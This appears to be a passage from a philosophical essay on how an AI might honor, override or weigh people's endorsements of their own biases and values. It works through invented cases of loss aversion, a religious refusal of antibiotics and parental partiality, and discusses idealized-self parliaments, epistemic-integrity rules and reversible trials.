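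Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest using a parliament to resolve disagreement between idealized selves. The AI would simulate versions of a person from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another. Muehlhauser and Williamson also point out that CEV's estimate of people's values only has to be accurate enough to produce a good result, so it can tolerate some imprecision that would make a philosophical definition fail. But someone still has to choose the parliament's members. If most seats went to Martins who had obeyed the ban, the parliament would uphold it.

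A more cautious policy is to override people only when nearly all their plausible idealized selves agree. Carlsmith thinks his own idealized selves would disagree about many things, but that hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks. If Martin wants to live, most versions of him who had read the medical studies, in whatever order, would presumably want antibiotics. Fully informed versions of Ana might split fairly evenly over the coin toss.

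Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a reason for restraint even when it is clear what the informed self prefers. He argues that my informed self can't reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, and that I must be able to acquire the desire rationally. What it can want for me is therefore limited by what it could reliably tell me. An informed Ana could explain to Ana how losses feel, but an informed Martin may have no way to persuade Martin, in which case he couldn't reasonably want Martin to want antibiotics. Even on this view, antibiotics could still cure Martin, and an AI could give them to him without first changing what he wants.

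### Weighing: how much is an endorsement worth?

Some endorsements are too qualified for either of these policies. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything. He doesn't want to give this up, but he would like to care slightly less about it and slightly more about fun, as his friend Gail does. A procedure that can only keep or discard his seriousness can't give him what he wants.

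Weighing fits such cases, and it lets a designer use several kinds of evidence about an endorsement. A person may hold it strongly or weakly, and know a lot or very little about what is at stake. It may also depend heavily on the bias it protects, which the removal test helps to find out. Suppose a designer scores each of these from 0 to 1 and combines them. The scores below are invented:

| Endorsement | Strength | Information | Independence | Multiplied | Averaged |
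|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves of her loss aversion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| The father approves of putting his daughter first | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Martin approves of his belief about prayer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Suppose the AI keeps a share of Ana's extra weight on losses equal to the combined score. If it multiplies the scores, the toss is worth about +14, so the AI plays. If it averages them, the toss is worth −10, so the AI refuses. Ana's attitudes are the same in both calculations, so the AI's choice depends on a formula she has probably never thought about.

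Multiplication seems right for Martin, because fervor shouldn't make up for ignorance. But it gives the father a weight of only 0.09, and if the AI applied that weight to his love itself, it would remove most of that love.

The designer could instead discount only his approval and count the love in full. But if the AI also counts Ana's λ in full, it will refuse the toss whether or not she approves of her loss aversion. The important choice is then what to do by default with a disposition that nobody has endorsed. Endorsements make little difference if the default is to keep it, but if the default is to remove it, people lose any disposition they never thought to endorse.

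Pettigrew faces a similar choice of weights when he proposes that a person making a decision use a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. He spends the second half of his book on how to set those weights. An AI that used this method for Fernando while he was still working would have to decide how much weight to give the values of his retired self.

### The policies applied

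This table shows what an AI acting for each person would do. Martin has one row for his wishes about himself and another for his wishes about everyone else.

| Case | Honor | Override | Weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's coin toss | Refuses, even if her forecast of pain is wrong | Corrects the forecast, then plays if she only wants to avoid pain | Plays or refuses, depending on the formula |
| The father's Saturday | Helps his daughter | Helps his daughter, unless full information would change what he wants | Helps his daughter, unless the neighbor's child needs it far more |
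| Martin's own infection | Keeps the evidence from him and gives him no antibiotics | Treats him if an informed Martin would want it | Probably treats him, since his refusal is badly informed |
| Martin's plan for the hospitals | Counts his wish to close them in full | Drops the wish if it rested on his belief about prayer | Gives the wish little weight |

The father gets much the same treatment under each policy because his partiality doesn't rest on a mistake. The policies might treat him differently if he wanted to hire his daughter over a better candidate. An AI that honored his approval would still go along with the hire, while one that weighed it would also have to consider the other candidate.

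Honoring Martin's wish about the hospitals doesn't by itself mean closing them, because other people's values also count. But if enough people shared his belief and his ban, nothing in the policy would stop them from closing the hospitals.

### Correcting only the facts

Several rules fall between these policies. Armstrong's rule removes the effects of false beliefs but keeps a person's values, good or bad. It corrects Ana's forecast but leaves her λ and the father's love unchanged. It also removes Martin's wish to close the hospitals if he wants this only because he thinks they increase deaths. If he wants them closed because he finds medicine impious, the rule may keep the wish.

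Correcting facts settles fewer disputes than one might expect. Carlsmith lists eight ways in which someone's present attitudes might be mistaken. In one, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot built by aliens. Carlsmith thinks this is the only clear case in which a person merely has the facts wrong about how to get what he wants. The other cases include a man who can't bring himself to cut off his trapped hand to save his life, and a woman who has circular preferences among vacation destinations.

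The rule also assumes that truth takes priority, which Martin denies. Carlsmith wonders whether we should "force" full information on the idealized version of someone who has little interest in the truth and would choose to stop inquiring. He considers this a fairly minor worry about full information, but it is the same objection Martin raises.

Kanwal and Tran propose a less intrusive rule, which they call epistemic integrity. An AI need not correct anyone, but it must not act in ways expected to increase the factual errors that shape people's preferences. For forecasts, they suggest measuring error with a tool such as the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the probability someone gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

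Suppose prayer alone is followed by recovery from a certain infection 20% of the time, and Martin puts the chance at 90%. His average score is

0.2 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.65.

A child who has no idea and says 50% has an error of 0.25. Teaching her Martin's belief would raise that to 0.65, so the rule forbids the AI to do it. Hiding the studies from Martin leaves his error at 0.65, so the rule allows it. This holds even if he would otherwise have come across them next week, because the rule compares his error with what it was before the AI acted, not with what it would have been without the AI.

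That result is attractive, but it depends on what Kanwal and Tran call an appropriate evidential standard. They apply the rule only to factual errors, not moral disagreements, and advise caution where good evidence is scarce. Martin could reply that counting recoveries is the wrong way to judge prayer, and that putting God to the test is a sin. The AI would have to reject that reply before it could calculate his score.

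### Which changes of mind count?

A designer could also count only legitimate changes in people's views. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, draw this distinction for moral preferences. They want an AI to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those caused by tiredness or wandering attention.

In one study, people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as how many children each patient had and how long each had been waiting. The 404 participants in the analysis completed three to five sessions of 60 choices each, with six choices repeated. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated choices between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

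Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the study went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

Reasons would help with the kidney study but might not settle Martin's case. If he read the medical studies and changed his mind, most people would call this learning, but Martin today would call it giving in to temptation. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learned that it would convert him might refuse to read it, but if he did read it, he would think it had opened his eyes. Martin views the medical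 studies much as the altruist views the novel.

The comparison fails in one respect. How often prayer cures infections is a factual question, and the studies provide evidence about it. The novel changes what a reader cares about, and evidence of that kind cannot show whether the change is an improvement. Martin's ban is therefore harder to defend if he wants to protect a belief about infections than if he wants to protect his devotion to God.

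Carlsmith considers testing whether an influence is illegitimate by asking if the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who could convince an audience of anything would fail this test. But he notes that attachment to one's family also fails to some extent, since a person raised elsewhere would have become attached to different people. A strict version of the test would therefore rule out a father's love for his family as well as the speaker's manipulation.

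### Trying it for a month

If nobody can say in advance whether Ana would be better off without her loss aversion, perhaps she should try living without it. Kanwal and Tran recommend that an AI keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. They also suggest limiting how far and how fast the AI may shift people's preferences relative to some baseline. A reversible trial seems to fit both ideas.

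But someone has to make a decision at the end of a trial. If Ana's λ is 1 at the end of the month, she will refuse to go back, just as Ben refused to become loss averse. Asking her whether she is glad she changed raises the same difficulty that Sugden raised about Thomas's contentment with his operation. Carlsmith gives the example of a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to think that doing so is the highest good, and it is unclear whether they have learned something or become addicted.

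It would be better to let the treatment wear off and ask Ana again once her λ is back at 2.5. Before the trial, the treatment was worth −100 to her. If the month showed her that its losses were 50 instead of 100, it would now be worth

150 − 2.5 × 50 = +25,

and she would accept it by her own standard. If the losses turned out as she expected, she would refuse again, and an AI would have little reason to keep asking.

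Later approval can also fail to favor any option. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would find the book disappointing and wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards and wish she had. Another of Kanwal and Tran's rules is to check whether people will endorse how things went, judging by their later preferences. This rule could count against both of Cheragh's choices.

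A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. Ana might agree to lower her λ to 2.4 and see how she likes it. Martin would refuse the first step, because he can't unread a study and even a brief look at the evidence would break his ban. The father might also refuse, because a month of loving his daughter less could hurt her, and he may feel that being willing to try it would already be disloyal. Adopting a rule that favors trials means assuming that people's attachments are suitable to experiment with.

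### One's own life and other people's

Endorsements seem to deserve more respect when they concern a person's own life than when other people would bear the consequences. If Ana refuses a good bet, she forgoes the money herself. If an AI defers to her and rejects a project that exposes everyone to the same gamble, other people also lose the expected benefit, and they never approved of her loss aversion. An AI could honor her endorsement for her own bets but treat it as only one consideration when deciding on the project.

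The same rule would let Martin refuse antibiotics but not close the hospitals. It would mostly let the father decide how to spend his Saturdays, because the neighbor's child loses only some extra help. It would be much stricter about hiring.

Martin would deny that closing the hospitals burdens anyone, since he believes that medicine leads people away from God and that he would be saving them. To call his plan a burden, the AI has to use other people's view of their own interests rather than his view of them. That is easier to justify than overriding his view of his own interests, because those people have endorsements too, and an AI that honors endorsements can't ignore theirs in order to honor his.

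Leaving people alone in their own affairs is not a neutral rule either. Kanwal and Tran accept that non-intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and that protecting the person's agency may then require intervening. They describe all their rules as normative choices that others could make differently. Frankfurt's willing addict would reject an exception for addiction, since he approves of his craving and may be harming only himself.

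The line between one's own life and other people's is hardest to draw within a family. Suppose Martin's young son has the infection. Martin regards raising his son in the faith as the center of his own life, but the boy is the one who may die and is too young to have endorsed anything.
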